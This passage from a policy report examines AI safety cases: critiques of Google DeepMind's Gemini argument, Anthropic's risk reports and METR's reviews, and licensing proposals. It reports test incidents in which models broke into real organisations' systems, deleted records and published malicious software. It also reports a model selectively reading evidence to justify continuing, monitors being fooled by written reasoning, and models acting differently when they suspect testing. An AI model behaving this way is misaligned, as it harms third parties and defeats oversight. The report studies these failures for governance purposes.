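Nine of the 11 awareness tests depended on much the same ability, noticing that a configuration file needed changing. Suppose that a model with dangerous awareness had a 30% chance of failing one such test because it was bad at editing files. If the nine results were independent, it would fail all of them about once in 50,000 times. If the same weakness instead made it fail either all nine or none, the chance of failing all nine would be 30%, and the extra eight tests would add almost no evidence.

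The reviewers developed these problems into a counter-case, an argument that the original case does not justify its conclusion. One objection would apply to almost any set of tests. Systems that could cause severe harm may need a failure probability of around one in a billion, and by the 3/n rule a developer would need three billion trials without a failure to show this. AI developers can run tests in parallel far more cheaply than carmakers can drive miles, but even three billion trials would show little about a workplace unlike the tests.

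The reviewers also criticised the lack of proof that the model was not sandbagging. It is doubtful that any developer could prove this about a model that it can only observe from outside. It would be fairer to ask the developer to try hard to bring out hidden abilities and report what it tried.

### Oversight and the organisation

The reviewers wrote two further counter-cases, about the people around the model. The first challenges the assumption that staff will oversee a model as effectively as they oversee one another. Staff get tired, trust a system that has usually been right, and approve work under time pressure. Many copies of one model can also make the same mistake at once, which is less likely with human employees. If the model helps to write the monitoring software, that software may contain the model's mistakes too.

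This creates a route to harm that testing one model cannot rule out. An early model might introduce a small gap in the software that checks for dangerous behaviour, and a more capable successor might use the gap months later. The reviewers consider such routes low to moderate in plausibility, but increasingly likely. They also consider it highly plausible that, without strong oversight, staff will gradually hand over so much work to AI that they no longer understand the work well enough to step in. That could happen even if the model had no harmful aims.

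The other counterargument is that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the company that makes it. A result for one version of a model may not apply to the next, and commercial pressure may weaken the controls that the safety case relies on. The new UN vehicle rules include audits for much the same reason.

Google DeepMind later tested an early version of Gemini 3 Pro for stealth and awareness and applied the results to the released version, saying that general capability tests had shown no material change between the two. Reusing results this way is a reasonable way to save effort, but it adds another assumption that the developer must justify in a safety case.

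### Research or a basis for release?

It is unclear whether Google used the safety case to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company launched the model in late March 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that it had done so without a safety report, which critics called a breach of its public commitments. The safety case followed in May. The "model card", the official summary of the model's properties, cites the safety case, but the reviewers could not tell whether the case had supported the release or was exploratory research.

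Later documents suggest that it had no formal power to stop a release. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and illustrative, and sets no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. A model that passed more of the tests would therefore not automatically have failed a release check.

The argument still influenced Google DeepMind's judgement of Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. That conclusion relied on the first step of the argument, which the reviewers later found poorly supported.

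The reviewers judged the case by the standards they would apply to a release decision. If the case was only research, its lack of a full risk analysis is unsurprising and some of their criticism is too harsh. They say the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to Google DeepMind. But a reader who sees the case cited in a model card could reasonably assume it had supported the release, so the company should have stated the case's purpose.

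Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of the framework on 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review. The new version lists a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. The timing does not show whether the draft review influenced the new version.

### Searching for defeaters

Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose a more systematic way to find such weaknesses. Steve Barrett, the lead author, also led the Gemini review, which applied some of the same ideas. The proposal includes a checklist of defeaters for arguments that an AI model cannot assist cyberattacks, covering errors of reasoning, uncertainty about the future, missing risks and cognitive biases. For example, developers should check whether a key word changes meaning between one claim and the next, and whether they chose a test so difficult that a dangerous model might fail it.

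The team that writes the case first looks for weaknesses, partly by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Experts elsewhere in the company then challenge it, followed by outsiders. After each stage, the team changes the system or the argument. Until the team has resolved a defeater, it must treat the affected claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported.

Under this rule, the main claim in the Gemini case would have been unsupported, because Google DeepMind had listed several defeaters without resolving them. The company could then have narrowed the claim, gathered more evidence or openly accepted a stated risk.

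The authors also tried to estimate how likely each defeater was to be true. They asked 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to play experts in different fields, showed them one another's answers and repeated the process for up to five rounds. The method gave seven of eight defeaters in an existing cyber safety case a probability between 62% and 73%. Ten repetitions gave similar results, which shows that the method is consistent but not that it is accurate, because 50 copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes.

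A checklist is most useful when its questions require someone to check a fact. It is easy to answer yes to "Have you considered how the system interacts with others?" without doing so. A better question for the Gemini case would have been which Google services the model could change, and who could stop a bad change before it reached every user.

### Starting with hazards

Feakins and colleagues make a more basic criticism of AI safety cases in general. They think AI developers tend to argue that a model is safe because they found no serious problem when they tested it before release. Aircraft engineers also test engines against bird strikes, but an engine's safety case relies as well on decisions made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm.

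They want AI developers to start with hazard analysis. A developer would list the events that could cause harm, remove the causes it can and reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest. It would keep a hazard log, a running record of each danger and what people are doing about it. A named person or organisation would decide whether to accept the risk that remained. This invented entry shows how a log might have helped with the Gemini case:

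| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazardous event | A change written by the model disables a service used by millions of people |
| Possible causes | Sabotage; an honest mistake; a reviewer who approves the change without reading it |
| Controls | Release to 1% of machines first; automatic return to the old version if they fail |
| Evidence | Drills with deliberately faulty updates |
| Remaining risk | A fault that appears only after full release |
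| Owner | Head of infrastructure |

The entry starts with the damage, so it covers accidents as well as scheming. The controls also work no matter how stealthy the model is. A developer who started by asking whether the model could scheme might never have considered these controls.

Feakins and colleagues apply their whole-life approach to a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. The developer would consider what hazardous information to leave out of the training data, how to train the model to refuse dangerous requests and what further safeguards to add before release. It would keep monitoring the model after release.

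One difficulty with their proposal is that nobody can reliably predict how a change in training will affect a model's tendency to deceive, whereas engineers know a great deal about how metal cracks. A hazard log could therefore list "scheming" beside a training method that may not prevent it. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that many quantitative methods from older industries may not work for AI. The evidence in their example of a complete safety argument also comes from published research on various models, so the example does not show that a developer could complete one for a real product.

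The Gemini case left open who decides which harms count. Some AI safety cases cover only disasters that kill thousands of people or cost billions of dollars. Under such a definition, a developer could leave out a flaw that causes widespread but smaller harm. Developers have an obvious interest in where the threshold is set, so a regulator that relied on safety cases would probably have to set it.

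### When models outgrow the argument

An inability argument becomes harder to make as models improve. Planning, understanding other people's beliefs and recognising its own circumstances all make a model more useful, but they also make scheming easier. The reviewers point out that the developer is working to build the same abilities that its safety case depends on the model lacking. Nuclear operators also have to watch for changes that weaken their plants, such as ageing, but they are not trying to speed those changes up.

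The Gemini case shows that an inability argument also depends on factors outside the model, such as what it can access and how closely people monitor it. A company could invalidate the argument without changing the model, by giving it new permissions or cutting the time staff spend checking its work.

The outside review does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers explicitly did not try to prove that the model would cause severe harm, only that the published argument did not justify its strong conclusion. Google DeepMind may also have had better evidence that it did not publish. One case also cannot show how often other developers make the same mistakes, or whether inability arguments work better for more specific dangers. For instance, the claim that a model cannot explain how to make a particular toxin needs fewer assumptions about human oversight.

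Once a developer can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it needs another argument, such as that the model is trustworthy or that controls would stop it from causing harm. Google DeepMind says it monitors the reasoning and actions of its newer Gemini 4 Argon model for misalignment and stops the model when necessary. A safety case based on such controls would need evidence of how often the monitoring misses sabotage and whether it can stop the model in time. The 2025 case lacked this kind of evidence about oversight.

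## Anthropic's risk reports, their reviewers and the incidents of 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has already had to argue that models with some dangerous abilities are safe. It does so in published risk reports, which assess what its models might do and what would stop them. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the first report, Bowman (2025) said that without monitoring, current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things". In the summer of 2026, the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests, a more direct check than most published safety arguments for AI have faced.

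### From a pilot to a regular report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first of the reports. It came out in October 2025 and covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Its top claim was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that harmful actions the models took on their own would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and identified nine routes to catastrophic harm.

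No release depended on the pilot. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of new models, required an "affirmative case" about misalignment only when a model could automate AI research beyond a certain level. Anthropic (2025) had determined that Opus 4 was below that level, and described the report as "not currently load-bearing".

By February 2026, the threshold was getting hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) determined that its new model, Opus 4.6, also fell below the threshold, but admitted the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a second report, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

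Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 first argues that earlier models and the incentives in training gave little reason to expect dangerous hidden goals. It then cites Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of pre-release tests that found no such goals, and adds that Opus 4.6 was too unreliable at complex tasks to have undermined those tests. This last claim is an inability argument like the one Google DeepMind made for Gemini, but Anthropic uses it to defend the test results rather than as the whole case.

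Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its policy. Under the new version, it publishes a Risk Report on all its deployed models every three to six months, along with a "roadmap" of safety goals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic describes these goals as ambitious but not as hard commitments. The company also dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally, although it later clarified that it could still choose to pause.

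The rewritten policy made the reports more regular and wider in scope, but tied them less closely to decisions. The old policy at least stated in advance that certain findings would trigger certain duties. A nuclear operator at a hold point cannot proceed until ONR is satisfied, whereas Anthropic itself writes the report, judges it and decides how to respond.

### What METR could see

Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, to review its pilot sabotage risk report, and had a team of its own staff review it separately. METR's reviewers received redacted and unredacted drafts. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the overall risk rating but not with all the reasoning. It also acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

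Nikola Jurkovic and co-authors at METR then reviewed the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic showed them five passages it had removed from the public version, gave them a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) again accepted the overall rating. It first assessed the version of 11 February, then a revised version that it received from Anthropic on 3 March. METR published reviews of both on 12 March, explained how they differed and said it would publish another review if the final text changed in ways that affected its opinion. Readers can therefore see some of what outside pressure achieved, which is rarely possible with a British offshore safety case.

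METR disagreed more sharply with the section of the February 2026 Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. As in the Gemini review, this did not mean that the risk was high. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise this text too.

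Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August, included a more concrete measure. Anthropic took problems that its staff had already solved and counted how many a model could diagnose. Its strongest internal model diagnosed 62.8%, and Anthropic thought a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. An assessor can more easily question the choice of problems or the 85% mark than a general impression that the staff are still needed.

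Anthropic chose its own reviewer for the pilot. Since April 2026, its policy has let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The trust did not use this power for the August report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. Even a reviewer that takes no money from a developer depends on the developer for access to confidential evidence, and could lose that access by being too harsh.

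METR has also tried writing the assessment itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This approach gives the developers less control over which risks the assessor considers, but METR still needed them to take part.

### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. It reported three incidents on 30 July and later found a fourth. All four occurred in exercises built by an outside company, Irregular, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find hidden text. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

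The table draws on Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which the company published in September.

| Model | What it did | How its written reasoning treated the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and deleted records | As real, but part of the exercise |
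| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | As a replica of the internet, until it recognised its mistake and stopped |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | As simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real |

The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic searched. Someone who read 50 of those runs a week, chosen at random, for 40 weeks would have had an 8% chance of finding any of the six. Anthropic therefore has to rely on automated monitors to pick out the runs that people should read. Its first search, which used AI agents, missed a set of records that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

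The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem that July. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 such actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

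AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and had turned off some of their safety filters. Cyber Daily reports that a setup mistake also left the tasks with no apparent solution, and that the testers had not thought it necessary to forbid the models to deceive people. These conditions are unusual, but real workplaces also have impossible tasks and incomplete instructions.

### Did the incidents contradict the reports?

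The incidents did not contradict the top claim, which concerned catastrophes, because nothing close to one occurred. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or hid what they had done. The reports had mainly covered models with persistent harmful aims, but these models caused harm by pursuing an assigned task too far.

The incidents also fit poorly into the routes to catastrophe that Anthropic had listed. The August report has eight, including deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden weaknesses in code, tampering with the training of later models and escape from the company's control. None involves a model attacking a stranger's computer to finish a test. Mowshowitz objects that the report also leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats, and he sees incidental harm as a danger in its own right. His objection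 is a good one, because the damage from an attack does not depend on the model's reason for carrying it out.

Anthropic had seen milder versions of this conduct. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published in April, reported that the company's models had occasionally taken "concerning actions" to get around obstacles. But Anthropic had underestimated how far a model might go. In September it concluded that the incidents were more severe than anything in its earlier reports, but not a new type of misalignment.

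The evidence for the top claim held up less well. The alignment assessment was one of the claim's main supports, but Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether the target was real.

The fourth incident is particularly awkward because an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, before Anthropic published its report on that model in February. Anthropic did not find the record of the break-in until August, so neither Anthropic nor METR could have taken it into account. METR had examined the argument in unusual detail, but reviewing an argument could not reveal an event that the developer had not noticed. The Nimrod's reviewers had likewise overlooked fuel leaks that the maintenance staff had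 recorded.

Alignment tests also failed to clearly show an important difference between two versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version on tasks designed to teach it to stop at legitimate obstacles, and trained the other without them. The second version scored slightly worse, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more useful, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad conduct in the incidents.

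### What Anthropic revised

Anthropic first raised its alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". Seven weeks earlier, on 25 June, Anthropic (2026) had corrected the summary of its report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards, because the summary rated the risk "low" while the main text rated it "very low".

| Date | Assessment | Risk of catastrophe from misalignment |
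|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Risk Report, including an unreleased model | Low |

Anthropic said when it released Fable 5.1 that the new rating reflected greater uncertainty after the incidents. Mowshowitz reports that the company still thought its arguments probably supported "very low", but he is inclined to call the risk "medium". Neither side can settle the matter, because the ratings have no strict definitions. By contrast, an operator can calculate whether it meets ONR's basic safety levels, though those levels may be too cautious.

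The August report does have a formula. Anthropic considers the misalignment it knows about, a hidden kind that would affect most of a model's behaviour, and a hidden kind that appears only in particular circumstances. For each, the expected harm is:

probability × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Suppose, with invented figures, that the last kind has a 5% chance of happening and would cause $10 billion of harm, and that safeguards would prevent 90% of that harm.

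- Safeguards work as expected: 5% × $10 billion × 10% = $50 million
- Safeguards prevent only half: 5% × $10 billion × 50% = $250 million

Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can measure these quantities. The formula still shows how much the rating depends on monitoring, and the incidents exposed a serious flaw in that monitoring. In September, Anthropic took the monitoring system described in the August report and ran it on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

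The filters against cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products would have stopped the three main incidents, but the company had switched such filters off for the exercises. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced further measures, including monitors that halt a test when a model probes its boundaries or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The company also set conditions for outside testers and expanded its pre-release tests to include exercises like the ones that had gone wrong.

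Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently mistaken real targets for simulated ones. By September, it had concluded that Mythos 5 was selecting and interpreting evidence to justify continuing. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have relied on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

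AISI's incident was harder to explain by the model wrongly believing it was in a simulation. In an October analysis listed among its publications, AISI replayed the test and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the model did not attack less often.

METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. It would have access to records beyond the period in which they occurred and to employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement provides for eight weeks of work, with an option to extend. This investigation goes well beyond reviewing a finished report and might turn up records that contradict the company's account.

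The August report also covered a safeguard that had been missing without anyone noticing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company checked the affected conversations with another model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from authorised attempts to break the safeguards, and staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the remaining 62. Anthropic corrected its February report and acknowledged that other such gaps now seemed more likely. An operator should respond to a defeater this way, although the February claim was already wrong when Anthropic published it.

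### Evidence that is getting harder to read

Developers check whether a model is misaligned mainly by testing it or by reading the reasoning it writes while it works. Both methods are becoming less reliable.

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reports that in 96% of cases an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. If a developer runs 500 tests and sees no harmful behaviour, the 3/n rule would normally rule out a rate of harmful behaviour above 0.6%. But if the model suspects a test in 96% of those runs, only 20 show how it behaves without that suspicion, and 20 clean runs rule out only a rate above 15%.

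The calculation is pessimistic, because a model that mentions the possibility of a test may not act on it. Suspecting a test could also make a model behave worse. In 150 runs of a simulated version of the Anthropic exercises, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Suspicion of a test may therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, so an assessor cannot correct the score by a fixed amount.

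The second source of evidence is the model's written reasoning. AISI found that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. This affects one of the main claims in Anthropic's August report, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Part of the evidence for that claim was that the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

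A monitor that watched only the model's actions, not its reasoning, would have helped with Mythos 5. But Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if the model had not written about the harm it was causing. AISI also found that recent models, when told to escape from weak simulated enclosures, evaded an actions-only monitor more often than earlier models had. It concluded that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

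### Models that stayed unreleased

An internal assessment can still stop a release. OpenAI withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model after one. Withholding a finished model is better evidence that an assessment mattered than a report published with a launch, because the company gives up revenue. But outsiders cannot tell from a decision OpenAI made for itself whether it would apply the same standard to its next model.

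Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no plan to release a model that appears to be more powerful than its Mythos models. Mowshowitz thinks this may be because the model is dangerous, because releasing it could help competitors, or because it is specialised for internal work.

Keeping a model inside the company prevents public misuse but leaves many of the sabotage routes open. The model can still write Anthropic's code or help train its successors, even if no customer ever uses it. Anthropic now holds a formal review before wide internal use, and it first tried Model 2 in parts of the company with stronger controls. The internal review is shorter than the one before a public release, and most of its evidence comes from earlier versions of the model.

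## Proposals to license frontier AI models on a safety case

Anthropic decides for itself whether its risk reports justify releasing a model. British MPs, a panel of experts in California and several campaigners want a public authority to have more of that power, as regulators have over nuclear sites and offshore platforms. No law in the EU, the United States or Britain yet requires developers to have a safety case accepted before they release a frontier AI model. In the summer of 2026, however, the US government began deciding in practice when the public could use some new models.

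### The law in December 2026

| Place | What the developer must produce | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A report on each of the most capable models, justifying why its risks are acceptable | None |
| California | A published safety framework | None |
| Britain | Nothing; companies let AISI test their models voluntarily | None |
| United States (federal) | Nothing by statute; the government has an unpublished "voluntary" framework | None by statute, but the government has held back models from two companies |

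The European Union comes closest to requiring a safety case. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the 2025 Code of Practice describes one way to fulfil them. A developer that signs the Code sends the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The developer can release the model without the AI Office's approval, but the European Commission can later order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

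California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they apply national and international standards to their frontier models, but no official has to find the framework adequate. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government bodies ways to check the companies' claims. The aim is to gather evidence for later rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

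A second Californian law, SB 813, creates a category of officially recognised auditors called independent verification organisations. The state has until January 2028 to set the criteria for recognising them. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that developers do not have to hire one to release a model. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Earlier drafts, which appear in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave developers a stronger incentive through two provisions that legislators later dropped. Private bodies would have certified models as safe, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise.

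British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block a release they consider too risky, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. AISI needs the developer's cooperation to do either.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to share advanced models with the government before release. The order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, its newest public model, and Mythos 5, the restricted version.

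According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. The department used export controls, which it normally applies to goods and software leaving the country, and reportedly gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to comply. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

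The government disclosed no specific threat. An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do what the researchers had made Fable 5 do, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

Anthropic could have developed one claim from its reply in a safety case, and a regulator could have tested it. Suppose assessors gave 100 hacking tasks to Fable 5, with its safeguards bypassed, and to the best model already on the market. If Fable 5 completed 62 tasks and the other model 60, Anthropic's claim would look sound. If the other model completed only 15, the government would have had a good reason to act. A published test would also need a maximum acceptable gap and a set number of tasks, because with 100 tasks chance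 alone could easily produce a gap of ten points.

The department lifted the controls after 19 days. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. These are sensible conditions for a licence, but they do not show what risk justified the order or what had changed by 1 July. Another developer could not use them to tell whether its own model would pass.

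On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a general release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's agreement was hardly voluntary, since the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, made a more basic criticism in *What Should Be Done*, on his blog Hyperdimensional. He wrote that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration. Without a standard, he argued, officials would refuse every request to release a powerful model. Ball had an interest in the outcome because he worked for OpenAI, whose model the government was then holding back. But he also thought the government's safety concerns were legitimate,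 and had earlier joined Frazier in proposing a period for officials to examine models before release.

His prediction was too pessimistic, because the government approved GPT-5.6 twelve days later, but the approval did not address his criticism. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two assessments are not independent.

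An unpublished standard also makes abuse hard to detect. Conner worries that officials could give a political ally early access to a model, or approve one company's model and delay a rival's. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic, with which it had been in dispute over military use of Claude. Conner acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. If the government published its test and gave written reasons, a court or legislator could investigate which explanation was right.

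The US government therefore had a power before release that the EU's AI Office and California lack, but it had not said what a developer must demonstrate. Without a known standard, Anthropic and OpenAI could not gather the evidence to meet it in advance and could only negotiate.

### Who would write, check and refuse

Buhl and colleagues at GovAI discuss how developers and governments could use safety cases for frontier AI. A company could use one to decide for itself whether to release a model, or a regulator could require one and judge it. They also discuss what has to improve before such decisions can rely heavily on safety cases. Their paper is more an account of the method than a plan for a particular licensing body.

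The House of Commons business committee makes a firmer proposal in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It lists ten gaps in British protection, including no safety evidence before release, no independent verification and no power to halt deployment. The Society for Computers and Law (SCL) reports that the committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. The regulator could delay or prohibit deployment and pause dangerous training and testing.

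California's governor published recommendations from a four-person panel on the same day, 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel also wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies.

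ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes the strictest regime. Its plan, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would turn AISI into a regulator that issues three kinds of licence. Developers would need a licence to train a large model, data centres to run large amounts of computing power, and companies to build applications on a licensed model. Nobody could develop or deploy a system without a robust safety case for its "capabilities of concern".

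| Proposal | Who writes the case | Who checks it | What sets the threshold | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues | Developer | The company or a regulator | The body making the decision | The company or a regulator |
| Commons business committee | Developer | Independent evaluators | Ministers, with AISI's technical advice | A new regulator |
| California panel | Developer supplies evidence; no safety case as such | Licensed auditors | State standards | The state, by emergency shutdown |
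| ControlAI | Developer | AISI, as regulator | Computing power, tests of general ability and a list of banned abilities | AISI; a new board could order shutdowns |

The Commons committee and ControlAI disagree about whether AISI should be the regulator. Making it the regulator would put the government's best technical staff in the body that decides on licences. But companies now give AISI access voluntarily, and they might share less with a body that could use the information to refuse them a licence. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also argues against making AISI a regulator. The committee's plan keeps AISI's scientists separate from the regulator, but it requires a second body that can understand their work.

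The California panel's emergency power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. This power helps after a failure, but a regulator that can act only in an emergency must first recognise the danger. British offshore rules instead place the burden on the operator before production starts.

### Which models need a licence

ControlAI's training licence would apply to models that take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Its data-centre licence would start at 10¹⁷ calculations a second. A centre of that size would need 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years, to do 10²⁵ calculations. The low limit makes it harder for a developer to split a large training run among many small centres. It would also cover centres with only about 100 advanced AI chips, which can reach 10¹⁷ calculations a second at full speed.

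A developer can estimate computing power before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to danger and becomes less useful as training methods improve. Suppose the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and a developer could then train an equally dangerous model without a licence.

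A threshold based on ability would follow the danger more closely, but nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen considers the definition of a "covered frontier model" the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* offers a workable compromise, in which officials could keep their most sensitive tests classified and publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or ability, so that developers at least know whether they face a review.

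### How much risk a licence would allow

No government has said what probability of disaster it would accept from a frontier model. Californian law defines a catastrophe as a single event that, through specified routes such as a cyberattack, kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in theft or damage, but it does not set an acceptable probability for such an event. The developers who gave evidence to the Commons committee said they would not release unsafe models, but SCL reports that they apply different thresholds and judge their own compliance.

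The committee says ministers should set the limits and be accountable to Parliament for them. They would have to consider all models together as well as each one separately. If ministers accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year from 30 licensed models combined, each model's equal share would be 1 in 300,000. No realistic test could show directly that a model met such a limit, for the same reason that 50,000 miles of driving cannot establish a robotaxi's death rate.

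A licensing body could start work without that precision. It could ask the two ALARP questions: what more could the developer do, and why should it not do it? It could also set conditions that assessors can check, such as requiring a developer to show that its monitoring catches 95 of 100 planted acts of sabotage and that its staff can shut down the model within ten minutes. The California panel wants a similar check, in which developers demonstrate an emergency shutdown. Such conditions would let a regulator refuse a developer that had no working controls, though meeting them would not prove that the risk is 1 in 300,000.

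### How many assessors a regulator would need

The review of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case took about four person-months and covered one kind of risk. That figure is a starting point for a rough estimate of how much work licensing would take.

Conner names eight companies that develop frontier models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Suppose the first three each release six models a year and the other five each release two, for a total of 28. Suppose also that each safety case covers four kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, sabotage by the model and automated AI research, and that each assessor works ten months a year.

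- Work for each model: 4 risks × 4 person-months = 16 person-months
- Full review of every model: 28 × 16 = 448 person-months, or about 45 assessors
- Full review of 8 new models and a quarter of the work for 20 upgrades: 8 × 16 + 20 × 4 = 208 person-months, or about 21 assessors
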